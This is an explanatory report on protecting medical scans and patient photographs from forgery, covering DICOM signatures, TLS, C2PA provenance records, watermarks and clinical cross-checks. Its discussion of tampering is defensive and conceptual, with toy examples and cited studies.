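A valid digital signature on a scan shows that someone with a particular private key signed exactly this data. The check doesn't depend on what the image looks like, so it detects even a visually perfect forgery if the forger changed the scan after it was signed and doesn't have the key. The DICOM standard has included signatures since 2001, but hospitals seem to use them very little.

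### Signing one CT slice

Signing starts with a hash, a short number that software calculates from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits, and a tiny change to the file produces an entirely different result. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words as stored differ by only one bit.

Four pixels are enough to show the method, though a real CT slice has at least 512 by 512. Suppose their values are 10, 52, 31 and 11, and the hash is the remainder after dividing their sum by 33.

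1. The scanner calculates the hash. The sum is 104, so the hash is 5. A real scanner would include some header fields as well.
2. The scanner signs the hash with its private key. In RSA, the method in DICOM's current rules, the signature is hᵈ mod n, where h is the hash, d is the private number and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. With d = 7 and n = 33, 5⁷ is 78,125 and the signature is 14.
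3. The scanner writes the signature into the file's header with a certificate, which names the owner of the key and gives the public numbers, here e = 3 and n = 33.
4. The viewer calculates the hash of the pixels it received, which is 5. It then recovers the signed hash from the signature as 14³ mod 33, which is also 5, so the signature is valid.

Suppose an intruder brightens the second pixel from 52 to 66. The sum becomes 118 and the hash 19, but the signature still gives 5, so verification fails. The correct signature for the altered slice would be 13, and the intruder needs the private number to calculate it.

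Real signatures use much larger numbers, because anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private number from that. They also need a better hash than the sum in the example, which an intruder could leave unchanged by brightening one pixel by 1 and darkening another by 1. A secure hash function makes it practically impossible to find changes that leave the hash the same. Researchers can now make two different files with the same hash under MD5, an older function. DICOM (2026) still allows it for signatures, with a note that MD5's inventors advise against it.

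The viewer also needs a reason to trust the certificate, since an intruder could make a key pair and a certificate with the scanner's name on it. Under DICOM, each site decides how to establish that trust. A hospital can issue certificates itself or use a certificate authority, an organisation that attests to who owns a key.

### What the signature covers

The device that makes an image can add what DICOM (2024) calls a creator signature. This must cover at least the pixels, the equipment details and the identification numbers of the image, series and study. It does not have to cover the patient's name. Somebody could therefore put another patient's name on the CT of the woman with the cough, and a signature over only the minimum fields would still verify. The study number would still be hers, so comparing the scan with the hospital's records could expose the swap.

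Manufacturers may sign more fields. DICOM also has an authorization signature for the technician or physician who approves the image. The system identifies that person by a login or smart card. In *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft revision by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, this signature covers any values that the person can verify, such as those on the screen. These would normally include the patient's name.

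Each signature covers one file, and many CT scanners store every slice as a separate file, so an intruder could delete the slices that show a tumour without invalidating the signatures on the others. The gap in the slice numbers might reveal the deletion, but only if a person or program checks for it.

The date in a signature is weak evidence too, because it comes from the signer. Someone who steals a scanner's key could alter an old scan, sign it again and enter the original date. A certified timestamp makes this harder. The signer sends a hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs the result, so the altered scan would have no timestamp from the original date. DICOM permits these timestamps but doesn't require them.

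### What happened before the signing

A signature can't expose changes made before the signing, which matters most for older scanners that can't sign images themselves. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, describe a workaround by Kroll and colleagues, in which a small computer receives the scanner's images, signs them and forwards them to the archive. The hospital doesn't have to replace the scanner, but the cable between the scanner and the computer is left unprotected. Mirsky and colleagues needed only 30 seconds to install their interception device on such a link. If an intruder put a similar device on that cable, the computer would add valid signatures to any forged images.

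Signing the scan also leaves other parts of the patient's record unprotected. Hospitals exchange diagnoses and drug doses over HL7, an older messaging standard with almost no security features. Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, found 917 HL7 services open to the internet in October 2025. None showed signs of genuine user authentication, and only 14 appeared to check the sender or receiver. The team didn't try to alter any records, but assumes that an intruder could do so on almost all of these systems. If so, an intruder might be able to change a patient's diagnosis even when the scan it was based on is signed.

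### Encryption protects the journey

Encryption in transit protects data while they travel between two machines. The usual method is TLS, which also secures websites. The two machines agree on secret keys, and the sender encrypts the data and attaches a code to each portion so that the receiver can detect changes. Under the TLS rules in DICOM, both machines must drop the connection if one of these checks fails.

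TLS protects a scan only until it arrives. The archive then decrypts and stores the file, and an intruder in the archive can change it without TLS detecting the change. When the archive later sends the altered scan to a radiologist, TLS protects the altered version. A signature stays in the file and can still be checked after storage and forwarding, but it doesn't hide the image from anyone, so a hospital needs both TLS and signatures.

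Plain hashes, or checksums, are more common in research archives. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) describes how archives record a hash when a file arrives and recalculate it later to detect damage from faulty storage. This works well against accidental changes, but computing a hash requires no secret key, so an intruder who can change both the scan and the stored hash can make them match.

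| Method | Detects accidental damage | Detects deliberate changes | Works after the file arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Yes | Only if the intruder can't replace the hash | Yes |
| TLS | During transfer | During transfer | No |
| Digital signature | Yes | After signing, unless the intruder has the key | Yes |

DICOM has supported TLS since 2000. Its current rules require TLS 1.2, allow TLS 1.3 and forbid settings that leave the data unencrypted. Such a setting may explain why Mirsky and colleagues could read images that the hospital was sending over TLS. The supplier of the hospital's image archive, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals did not enable encryption because "it is not common practice". Some of the supplier's products couldn't encrypt at all.

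DICOM also defines an encrypted file format, mainly for discs and other portable media, that can carry a signature. Eichelberg and colleagues point out that hospitals must decrypt these files before sending them over a DICOM network connection.

### How many hospitals sign their scans?

In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues wrote that they had never seen a digital signature in use within a PACS, although some PACS suppliers offered them. A year later, Eichelberg and colleagues reported that most scanners didn't support digital signatures.

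The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less direct but gives little reason to think much has changed. In March 2026, RSNA still listed signatures added at capture among recommended safeguards against forged X-rays. It suggested linking them to the technologist, which would also show who was responsible for the image.

Internet scans have found that few exposed systems use even encryption, which is easier to introduce than digital signatures. Brüggemann and colleagues found 9,141 DICOM services in October 2025, of which 410 (4.5%) answered over TLS. Of the 4,562 that then accepted a DICOM connection, only 66 did so over TLS. Some of these services were probably decoys, but Yaben and colleagues filtered out decoys and found no encryption on any of the remaining openly accessible systems.

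Neither team checked stored images for signatures, and systems open to the internet are probably worse run than those behind a hospital's firewall. A well-managed hospital could be signing every scan without showing up in either study. Still, signing takes more work than turning on TLS, so it is probably not much more common.

One reason is that signing is optional. A product can follow DICOM's creator signature rules and leave every image unsigned, because under those rules it "may" include a signature but doesn't have to. Brüggemann and colleagues point out more generally that DICOM doesn't require suppliers to build its security features or hospitals to use them.

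The rules also specify a 1993 certificate format that, according to Zhang, Ge and colleagues, most certificate authorities, systems and software libraries no longer support. A hospital that wanted to start signing might struggle to get suitable certificates. Their draft switches to the current format, drops MD5 and SHA-1 for new signatures, and requires RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, which means that n has more than 900 digits. It also adds a newer family of signature methods based on elliptic curves, and it keeps signing optional.

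Old equipment will slow any change. Service engineers typically install a scanner's private key and certificate when they configure it, and somebody has to replace them when they expire or if someone steals the key. Mirsky and colleagues note that CT scanners rarely get software updates. They also cite a 2018 US government warning about scanners with passwords written permanently into the software, which is a reason to doubt that every scanner would keep its key secret.

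A signature also protects a scan only if software checks it. Mirsky and colleagues tell administrators to confirm that radiologists' viewers verify signatures and that the certificates are valid. If only the archive checks signatures, an intruder on a radiologist's computer can alter the scan after that check.

If a hospital also accepts unsigned images, a forger can remove the signature, as Eichelberg and colleagues point out. The altered scan then looks like one from an old machine that doesn't sign. To prevent this, the hospital must keep a list of scanners that always sign, store it where the intruder can't edit it, and treat a missing signature from any of them as a failure.

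### Legitimate changes that break a signature

Hospital software routinely changes files for good reasons. A program may remove spaces from the end of a name or write the same number in a different form, and either change can invalidate a signature that covers the field.

DICOM gives archives two ways to handle signatures. An archive can guarantee to preserve every value bit for bit, without removing or reordering anything. Or it can verify the signatures on arrival, remove any that allowed format changes may have broken, and sign the parts it verified. The second approach is more flexible, but the radiologist then has to trust that the archive checked the scanner's signature, and an intruder who controls the archive could make it sign anything.

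Four other ordinary events cause trouble:

- **Corrected names.** If the technologist selected the wrong patient, staff have to change the name. A creator signature over the minimum fields survives the correction, but an authorization signature that covers the name does not. The more a signature protects, the more often honest corrections break it.
- **Compression.** Irreversible compression changes the pixels and so invalidates the signature. Zhang, Ge and colleagues' draft warns that compressed data can cause failures even when the pixels stay the same, because software may divide the data into different pieces.
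- **De-identification.** Before sharing scans for research, hospitals remove details that could identify patients. DICOM's instructions cover some 350 header fields, and software often replaces the study numbers that the creator signature covers. Many ultrasound machines write the patient's name into the picture itself, so removing it changes the pixels. The hospital can verify the original and sign the cleaned copy, but researchers then have to rely on the hospital's signature.
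- **Age.** Signatures typically last only a few years, because certificates expire and faster computers weaken old methods. Doctors may need to compare a new scan with one from ten years ago. Eichelberg and colleagues consider it impractical to keep re-signing a large archive. A certified timestamp can show that a signature existed before its certificate expired, but the timestamp eventually needs renewing too.

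The draft revision could make old signatures harder to check, because it would let a product support only the new methods. Such a product could not verify signatures made under the old rules. Suppliers could still choose to support both.

If a patient brings a disc of scans from another clinic, her hospital's viewer can check whether the signature matches the certificate on the disc. But if the clinic issued that certificate itself, the hospital has no independent reason to trust it. To verify signatures on each other's scans, hospitals would need a shared certificate authority or an agreed list of one another's certificates.

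A viewer should have at least three possible results for a signature check: valid, invalid and impossible to check. A scan isn't suspicious just because it comes from a small clinic that has never used signatures. Shahriyar and colleagues similarly record unknown origins separately from known ones in their simulated research archive.

### When verification fails in an emergency

Suppose a man arrives with signs of a stroke, and the signature on his head CT fails verification. Doctors need the scan to rule out bleeding before they give him a clot-dissolving drug, and he could lose brain tissue if they delay.

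Most signature failures would probably have innocent causes. Suppose one scan in 100,000 is forged, and harmless software changes break the signature on one authentic scan in 1,000 (both figures are invented). A scan whose signature fails then has only about a 1 in 100 chance of being forged. That is far too low to discard the scan, but high enough to justify a quick check before a dangerous treatment. If better software reduced innocent failures to one in 100,000, a scan whose signature failed would be as likely to be forged as authentic, so the failure would be a serious warning.

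DICOM's rules for software that verifies signatures don't specify what a doctor should do when a signature fails verification. Refusing to display the scan, as TLS rejects a damaged transmission, would be a mistake. A sender can usually repeat a transmission within seconds, but the hospital may have no other copy of the scan to hand. Blocking would also let an intruder make every scan unavailable by changing one pixel in each.

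A better approach is to show the image with a clear warning and have someone check the copy on the scanner's console, which the technologist may still have open. If the two match, the fault probably arose on the way to the viewer and the doctors can use the scanner's copy, although the comparison can't rule out tampering on the scanner. If they differ, or the console copy is gone, the team has to weigh the time needed for another scan against the risk of treating the man based on a false one. Staff should keep the failed file, because investigators will need it to find out what changed. The hospital should agree on this procedure in advance so that staff don't have to work it out while treating a stroke.

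### What US and EU rules require

US law regulates the cybersecurity of new medical devices but doesn't require signed scans. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) explains that Congress enacted section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. It covers "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Manufacturers must plan how to find and fix vulnerabilities, supply updates, list their software components and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security. The law applies to applications submitted since March 2023, so it doesn't by itself force anyone to upgrade a scanner the FDA cleared before then.

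*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026), the FDA's final guidance, recommends ways to meet these duties, including authentication and protecting data integrity. A signature could help with both, but the guidance doesn't mandate specific technical measures, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*. A manufacturer could propose other controls instead.

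The February version of the FDA's cybersecurity guidance replaced one from June 2025, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the revision as a minor update to match new rules on manufacturers' quality systems.

These rules apply to manufacturers, so a hospital can buy a scanner with good security features and leave them switched off. Hospitals also have duties under privacy law, and Yaben and colleagues argue that running imaging systems on the open internet without encryption or authentication violates HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and Europe's GDPR. That gives hospitals a reason to turn on TLS and logins, but it doesn't require them to sign each image.

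Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act deals with manipulated inputs more directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err, explicitly including adversarial examples. Much diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

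It is less clear how far Article 15 covers forged scans. If an attacker adds a convincing tumour to a scan and a model finds cancer, the model has read the image correctly, so a developer could argue that the fault lies with the hospital's archive. But the attacker has still changed the system's output. Either way, the article doesn't prescribe signatures, and it doesn't cover a forged scan that only a radiologist reads.

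Under the Act's original timetable, these duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, Article 15 does not yet bind makers of these devices in late 2026.

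## What do provenance records and watermarks add?

A digital signature shows that a scan has not changed since someone signed it, but little about its earlier history. Provenance records add that history, and watermarks put a signal into the pixels, where it can remain after a file has lost its record. A valid record or a detected watermark can be useful evidence of where an image came from, though the lack of either usually means very little.

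### What a C2PA record contains

A C2PA record is a set of signed statements attached to an image, video or sound file. A statement might name the camera, give the time of capture or list an edit. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, every standard record must indicate whether a program created the file or opened an existing one for editing. If the program created the file, the record must also give the type of source, such as a camera or a generative model. C2PA's specification lets creators and publishers decide whether to include a record and what to put in it.

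The program puts a hash of the file in the record and signs the record. Checking software then looks for a signed record, confirms that the signer has a valid certificate on a list of trusted signers, and compares the hash in the record with the hash of the file.

Even harmless recompression changes the hash, so some systems add a second link between the image and its record that tolerates small changes. This can be a watermark containing a reference number, or a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the image's general appearance. Either can be used to look up a copy of the record in a database. Two different images can have the same fingerprint, so Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a person review possible matches.

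### One photograph on its way to a clinic

Suppose a woman photographs a mole for an online dermatologist, and her phone attaches a provenance record to the picture. She crops and brightens it in an editing app, which keeps the phone's record and adds its own. She then sends it through a messaging service that compresses the picture and deletes both records. The table shows what the clinic could conclude if it received the picture at each stage.

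| Stage | Record | What the clinic can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| After capture | Valid, from the phone | The phone signed exactly this picture |
| After the edit | Valid, from the app | The app signed this version and listed a crop and a brightness change |
| After the upload | None | Nothing about the picture's origin |
| After a watermark leads to the stored record | Found, but the hash doesn't match | The picture probably comes from a recorded photograph, but somebody may have altered it since |

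If the messaging service had deleted the records without compressing the picture, the stored record's hash would still match. Young and colleagues count such a match as a high-confidence result, as they do a valid record attached to the file. They listed 60 possible combinations of results from checking the record, watermark and fingerprint, and only 20 gave high confidence. This count doesn't measure how often the checks succeed, because some combinations are much more common than others, though The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* calls it sobering.

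In most settings, a missing provenance record is practically no evidence of forgery, because a screenshot can remove the record and many cameras never create one. Suppose that 5% of authentic photographs reach a clinic with a record and that forgeries never do. A missing record is then 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely for a forgery as for an authentic photograph. If the clinic instead gives patients its own app, and 99% of authentic photographs from the app arrive with a record, a missing record is 1 / 0.01 = 100 times as likely for a forgery. The clinic therefore needs to know what share of authentic photographs should have a record before it can interpret a missing one.

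Phone users may not make that distinction. Google Messages began showing C2PA records in 2026, and Sood had to explain in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (2026) that the feature won't tell people whether a picture is real. Young and colleagues expect people to become more suspicious of media without records as records become common. That suspicion could be unfair to patients with older phones.

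### The case against relying on C2PA

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, argue that even the history in a C2PA record is not yet reliable enough for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They identify two security properties that the specifications claim and three more that they consider essential. In their view, C2PA achieves none of the five.

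| Property | Claimed by C2PA? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects tampering with the record | Yes | It may accept a record signed with a stolen key |
| Software detects changes to the protected parts of the file | Yes | It may accept a record signed with a stolen key |
| The signing device and the checking software agree on the time of signing | No | An attacker can replace the timestamp unnoticed |
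| Approved checking programs reach the same verdict | No | They sometimes contradict each other |
| Software detects changes to any part of the file | No | The hash may leave out some parts |

The last problem comes from the "exclusion range", a set of positions in the file that the hash skips. It exists partly for privacy, so that someone can remove the location from a photograph without breaking the signature, but it also lets someone insert a false one. The team did this to a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and an approved program displayed the false location without detecting the change. The picture itself was still protected, but the false location would have misled an insurer checking where an accident happened.

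Stolen keys are more serious because a thief can use them to sign anything. The usual remedy is to revoke the key's certificate, which works only if the software that verifies signatures also checks for revocations. C2PA makes this check optional, again for privacy, because asking an outside service about a certificate can reveal which files someone is checking. It also forbids downloadable lists of revoked certificates, although the team says these would protect privacy better.

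This weakness affected a Nikon camera. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, a user named Adam Horshack showed that the Z6 III could sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking program still reported such a signature as valid. Another approved program, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. Horshack's test was a demonstration, not a known fraud, but it used a camera on sale to the public.

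Like DICOM signatures, C2PA records can stop working as they age. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

The claim that C2PA achieves none of its goals is probably too strong if it covers ordinary use. In an undated talk notice published by UMBC, the university where most of them work, the same group grants that C2PA makes its statements tamper-evident. The two positions are compatible if C2PA fails only when a key is stolen or misused. As long as the key is safe, changing a signed statement still breaks the signature.

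C2PA has fixed some of the problems. Version 2.3 of its specifications and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining ones. C2PA does not appear to have published a detailed reply.

### Origin and truth

Defenders of provenance records point out that the records were never meant to prove what happened, and C2PA itself says the same. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, write that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. The Decoder reports that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist and a contributor to their report, said the aim is to label where something came from.

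Golaszewski and colleagues agree that provenance and truth are different. This defence therefore answers people who expect a record to prove that an injury is real, but not the team's main criticism, which is about origin. If an attacker can replace a timestamp, the record may be wrong about when someone signed the picture, which is the kind of fact it is supposed to establish.

The Microsoft report supports part of the criticism, concluding that high confidence isn't feasible when a conventional offline camera adds the record, because the camera's owner can tamper with its hardware and software. Since version 2.3, C2PA's approval programme has assigned security levels to signing certificates, so a checking program could show that one record deserves more trust than another. Golaszewski and colleagues complain that the programme sets no security requirements for the checking programs themselves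 and relies largely on what companies report about their own products.

### Signing inside the camera

In many cameras, the image sensor sends its data to a separate processor, which creates the file and signs it. Jang (2025), in *Signing Right Away*, points out that the connection between them usually lacks both encryption and a way to confirm the sender. If someone feeds a false picture into this connection, the processor signs it as a photograph. The cable between an old CT scanner and a separate signing computer has the same weakness.

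To protect the connection, Jang's design has the sensor and processor first prove their identities to each other. The sensor then encrypts the data, adds a code that exposes any change, and numbers each frame so that nobody can replay an old one. A protected area of the processor, separate from the phone's ordinary software, creates and signs the final file. This would also make the signing key harder to steal. Jang cites a security firm that extracted keys from Canon and Nikon cameras.

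Researchers at ETH Zurich have built a chip that signs data inside the sensor, according to PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026). An attacker would have to physically tamper with the chip, but manufacturers would need to redesign their sensors to use it. In CT, such a chip would sign the X-ray measurements, not the finished image, so the software that computes the image would have to check that signature and then sign its own result.

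Current products are less secure than these designs. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) reports getting a phone camera app with C2PA's highest current security rating to sign an AI-generated image.

Even a perfectly secure camera will sign a photograph of a screen. The provenance record is then accurate, because the camera did take the picture, but the scene on the screen may never have existed. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to detect such photographs by checking whether the subject is three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service* reports that Sony began offering the check to individual photographers in December 2026.

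A depth check could help a dermatologist who receives a picture of a mole, but it wouldn't expose a painted rash on a real arm. It would also help little with photographs of X-ray films, which are flat even when authentic.

### Fragile watermarks and the clinical objection

A fragile watermark breaks when someone alters the image even slightly, and it can show where the change is. Suppose a scanner divides a 512-by-512-pixel CT slice into 4,096 squares of 8 by 8 pixels. For each square, it uses a secret key to calculate a 64-bit code from the pixel values, ignoring the last binary digit of each value. It then writes the code into those last digits, one bit per pixel.

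If an intruder later adds an 11-millimetre nodule to a scan with pixels 0.7 millimetres wide, the nodule is about 16 pixels across and touches roughly four to nine squares. The codes in those squares no longer match, so the viewer can outline the squares. An ordinary signature would show only that something in the file had changed. For the man with a suspected stroke whose scan failed verification, the outline could show whether the change was in the image of his brain or of the table under his head.

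Fragile watermarks have drawbacks too. Irreversible compression breaks the codes everywhere, so the outline covers the whole slice. The viewer in this example also needs the scanner's secret key, so an intruder who steals the key from a viewer can forge the codes. A digital signature avoids that problem because the viewer needs only the public key.

The clinical objection to watermarks is that they alter the pixels doctors use for diagnosis. Changing a pixel's last binary digit shifts its value by at most one grey level, which nobody would see. The change would probably affect software more like random noise than like an adversarial example, but a hospital would still have to test this for every diagnostic program it used, and again after each update.

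Reversible watermarks answer the objection by letting the viewer restore the original exactly. One method uses gaps in the range of pixel values. Suppose 50 is the most common value in a scan and no pixel has the value 60:

1. The software raises every value from 51 to 59 by 1, which leaves no pixel at 51.
2. It goes through the pixels with the value 50, leaving a pixel at 50 to store a 0 and raising it to 51 to store a 1. The values 50, 53, 50, 58, 50 can therefore store the bits 1, 0, 1 by becoming 51, 54, 50, 59, 51.
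3. The viewer reads the bits from the pixels at 50 and 51, then lowers every value from 51 to 60 by 1. This restores 50, 53, 50, 58, 50.

A reversible watermark can include a signature over the original scan, which the viewer checks after restoring the scan. But the viewer must support the method, and irreversible compression in transit would destroy the watermark. A signature in the DICOM header protects the pixels equally well without changing them, so the main advantage of a reversible watermark is that it survives if software removes the header but leaves the pixels intact.

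### Robust watermarks on generated images

A robust watermark is designed to survive copying, compression and cropping, so it is suitable for marking the output of image generators. By May 2026, Google had added its SynthID watermark to more than 100 billion images and videos, and OpenAI was adopting it too, according to FutureFive's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026). If a claimant submits a fake X-ray made with one of these companies' image generators, an insurer may be able to detect the watermark even in a screenshot.

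In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well a robust watermark from Meta survives compression, cropping and simulated screenshots. The watermark stores 256 bits, and the team counted it as present if at least 192 (75%) were correct. An unmarked image should match about 128 bits by chance, with a standard deviation of 8, so the threshold is eight standard deviations above the chance average and false matches should almost never happen. The 500 unmarked images tested matched 50.2% of the bits on average. After each of these changes, every marked image still matched at least 90%.

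Real checking tools may be less dependable. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. Some of the labels may have been correct, because some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user noticing, as Young and colleagues point out.

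The lack of a watermark is weak evidence that an image is authentic. Young and colleagues say that skilled attackers can remove even the best watermarks, and consider a Californian requirement for marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" technically unrealistic. A forger can also choose a generator that adds no watermark. Nemecek and colleagues cite an audit that found adequate watermarking in only 38% of image generators.

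### When the record and the watermark disagree

The same study by Nemecek and colleagues showed that one file can carry a valid C2PA record and a watermark that contradicts it. The team generated 500 images with AI, added the watermark and attached records that mentioned only editing in a photo program. When they submitted one image to a public C2PA checking website, the site showed it as edited by a person, with no mention of AI. The site did warn that the signer was unrecognised, because the team had made its own certificate, but a certificate from a trusted company would have removed that warning.

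The record's signature was valid and the team didn't break any cryptography, but the record left the generator out of the image's history. The paper says C2PA doesn't oblige signers to disclose AI generation, although C2PA's guidance requires a program that creates content to give the type of source. But an editing program that opens an unlabelled picture may have no information about how it was made, and the checking website accepted the incomplete history.

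Checking both signals together exposes the contradiction:

| C2PA record | AI watermark | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None or invalid | Not found | The origin is unknown |
| None or invalid | Found | A generator probably made or edited the image |
| Valid, mentions AI | Found | The two signals agree |
| Valid, doesn't mention AI | Found | Something is missing from the history |
| Valid | Not found | The record is the only evidence |

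A simple program using these rules classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 with contradictory signals. However, the team controlled both the signing and the watermarking, and used only one watermark, which was very durable. If a forger removes the watermark, the false record remains and passes the joint check.

A contradiction doesn't prove fraud either. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to an authentic photograph. The resulting watermark is accurate, but a crude checking tool might label the whole picture as AI-generated. A claimant's opponent could discredit a real photograph of an injury this way. Young and colleagues recommend showing people the original picture and the edited area so they can judge whether the edit matters.

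### Medical use

C2PA could help with the legitimate changes that break a DICOM signature, such as compression, because a new record could list the change and link to the earlier version. The hospital would still need to trust each program in the chain.

It is unclear whether any maker of medical scanners or medical standards group has adopted C2PA. Canon began introducing a C2PA system for news organisations in May 2026 and said it was exploring other fields, including healthcare. The announcement covers two ordinary cameras and does not mention any medical products. Canon also warns that the capture time comes from the camera's internal clock and may be wrong, which would matter if a doctor needed to know whether a wound was photographed before or after an operation.

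Photographs that patients take may carry provenance records sooner than hospital scans do. From January 2028, according to Young and colleagues, California will require makers of new devices that record photographs, sound or video to offer a provenance option. Online clinics could then receive signed pictures without buying equipment, provided their upload systems don't delete the records.

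## When do independent checks expose a false input?

A second check helps most when an attacker would have to falsify it separately. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of forgeries. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But if both rest on the same falsified file, a forgery good enough to pass one will usually pass the other, and together they still miss about 10%. Most real pairs fall somewhere between:

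share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two checks each miss 10% of forgeries and their misses are independent, the pair misses 1%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (they always miss the same forgeries), the pair misses 5.5%, and half the benefit of the second check is lost.

The second check also adds false alarms. If each check independently flags 5% of authentic scans, a hospital that acts on either alarm investigates almost 10% of them. Requiring both alarms cuts this to 0.25%, but then the pair catches only 81% of forgeries.

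### Second opinions on the same file

A second radiologist who reads the same altered scan is a poor check. In the CT-GAN experiment, 29 of the 30 injected cancers misled all three unwarned radiologists. Adding more readers doesn't solve this, since most radiologists in the Edinburgh study failed to recognise one fake head CT and a majority vote would have accepted it. Language models have the same problem when a second copy supervises the first, because both process the same planted text.

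A forgery detector is somewhat more independent of the radiologist because it measures noise rather than anatomy, and a forger may have faked only one of them convincingly. A repeat scan, an earlier scan, another imaging method or a biopsy is better still because each adds a separate measurement of the patient.

Whether a second scan is an independent check depends on how it reaches the doctor. An intruder who controls the archive can also alter an earlier scan stored there. Software planted to alter any scan with a particular patient's name would also alter a repeat scan from the same scanner. A copy at another hospital, or an image shown directly on a different machine, would escape both attacks.

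### An added nodule

Suppose an intruder has added the 11-millimetre nodule to the CT of the woman with the cough. Her radiologist first compares the CT with a two-year-old scan that shows clear lungs. This takes minutes but doesn't expose the forgery, because a real cancer could have grown since then. Only a very recent scan would contradict the forged one.

Her doctors may then order a PET-CT, which shows where tissue takes up a radioactive sugar, as many tumours do. *The role of navigation bronchoscopy in the workup of lung lesions* describes how one hospital assessed lung transplant candidates with suspected nodules. Each candidate had a PET-CT and a calculated cancer risk before a lung specialist, an anaesthetist and a transplant consultant discussed the case. The PET-CT would image the spot again, but the discussion would add little if everyone started from the false CT.

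The next chance to expose a false input comes just before the biopsy. In a bronchoscopic biopsy, a doctor guides a thin tube through the airways to the nodule, often using a CT that is weeks or months old, according to *Same-Day Computed Tomographic Chest Imaging for Pulmonary Nodule Targeting* (Semaan, Lee and colleagues, 2016). The navigation system used in that study required a new CT on the day of the procedure. Doctors cancelled the procedure for eight of the 116 patients (6.9%) because the lesion had shrunk or disappeared, according to Medical Xpress' *Same-day CT imaging cuts unnecessary bronchoscopy* (2016).

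Nobody suspected forgery in those cases, since some real nodules clear up on their own. The same scan would also spare a patient with a forged nodule. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as advising doctors to consider new imaging after a significant delay, although they found it hard to say how long a delay is too long.

Some hospitals can also check during the procedure with cone-beam CT, in which an X-ray machine rotates around the patient on the table. *Efficacy and Safety of Cone-Beam CT Augmented Electromagnetic Navigation Guided Bronchoscopic Biopsies*, which describes 17 biopsies, notes that a biopsy may no longer be warranted if the target has shrunk or disappeared. By then the patient may already be under anaesthetic, and the paper leaves the best time for the first scan to further research.

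If all of this fails, the biopsy finds normal lung. But such biopsies often miss real nodules, so her doctors might assume the needle missed and try again.

These steps can protect the woman without revealing the forgery. If 6.9% of real nodules shrink or vanish before a biopsy, a vanished nodule is only about 14 times as likely after a forgery as without one. If one scan in 100,000 is forged, as in the earlier hypothetical example, the vanished nodule raises the odds of forgery to about 1 in 6,900, so her doctors would reasonably conclude that she had had an infection. Complete disappearance within a few days would be much stronger evidence of forgery.

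### An erased nodule

Now suppose the nodule was real and the intruder erased it. The radiology report mentions no nodule, so nobody orders the PET-CT, the same-day scan or the biopsy. The table compares the two cases and gives typical radiation doses in millisieverts (mSv). Natural background radiation gives a person roughly 2 to 3 mSv a year.

| Step | Delay | Dose and other costs | Nodule added | Nodule erased |
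|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the scanner's own copy | Minutes, if the copy still exists | No dose; staff time | Exposes the change | Exposes the change |
| Comparison with an earlier scan | Minutes | No dose; staff time | Nodule looks new | May show a nodule that is now missing |
| PET-CT | Days to weeks | Often over 20 mSv; expensive | Nothing at the spot | Not ordered |
| Repeat chest CT | Often weeks to months | 1.5 to 6 mSv; one more scan | Nodule has vanished | Not ordered |
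| Biopsy | Often weeks to months | Bleeding or a collapsed lung; expensive | Normal tissue | Not ordered |
| Later scan or new symptoms | Months to years | Lost treatment time | Usually too late to matter | Tumour has grown |

Erasing a real nodule from a scan is more dangerous than adding a fake one. A fake nodule leads to more tests, most of which would contradict it, whereas erasing a real one ends the testing, so a tumour can keep growing undetected. If its volume doubles every 150 days (an assumed rate), an 11-millimetre tumour is about 19 millimetres across after a year. Even an earlier scan that showed the nodule may not expose the forgery, because the radiologist could conclude that the nodule had cleared up.

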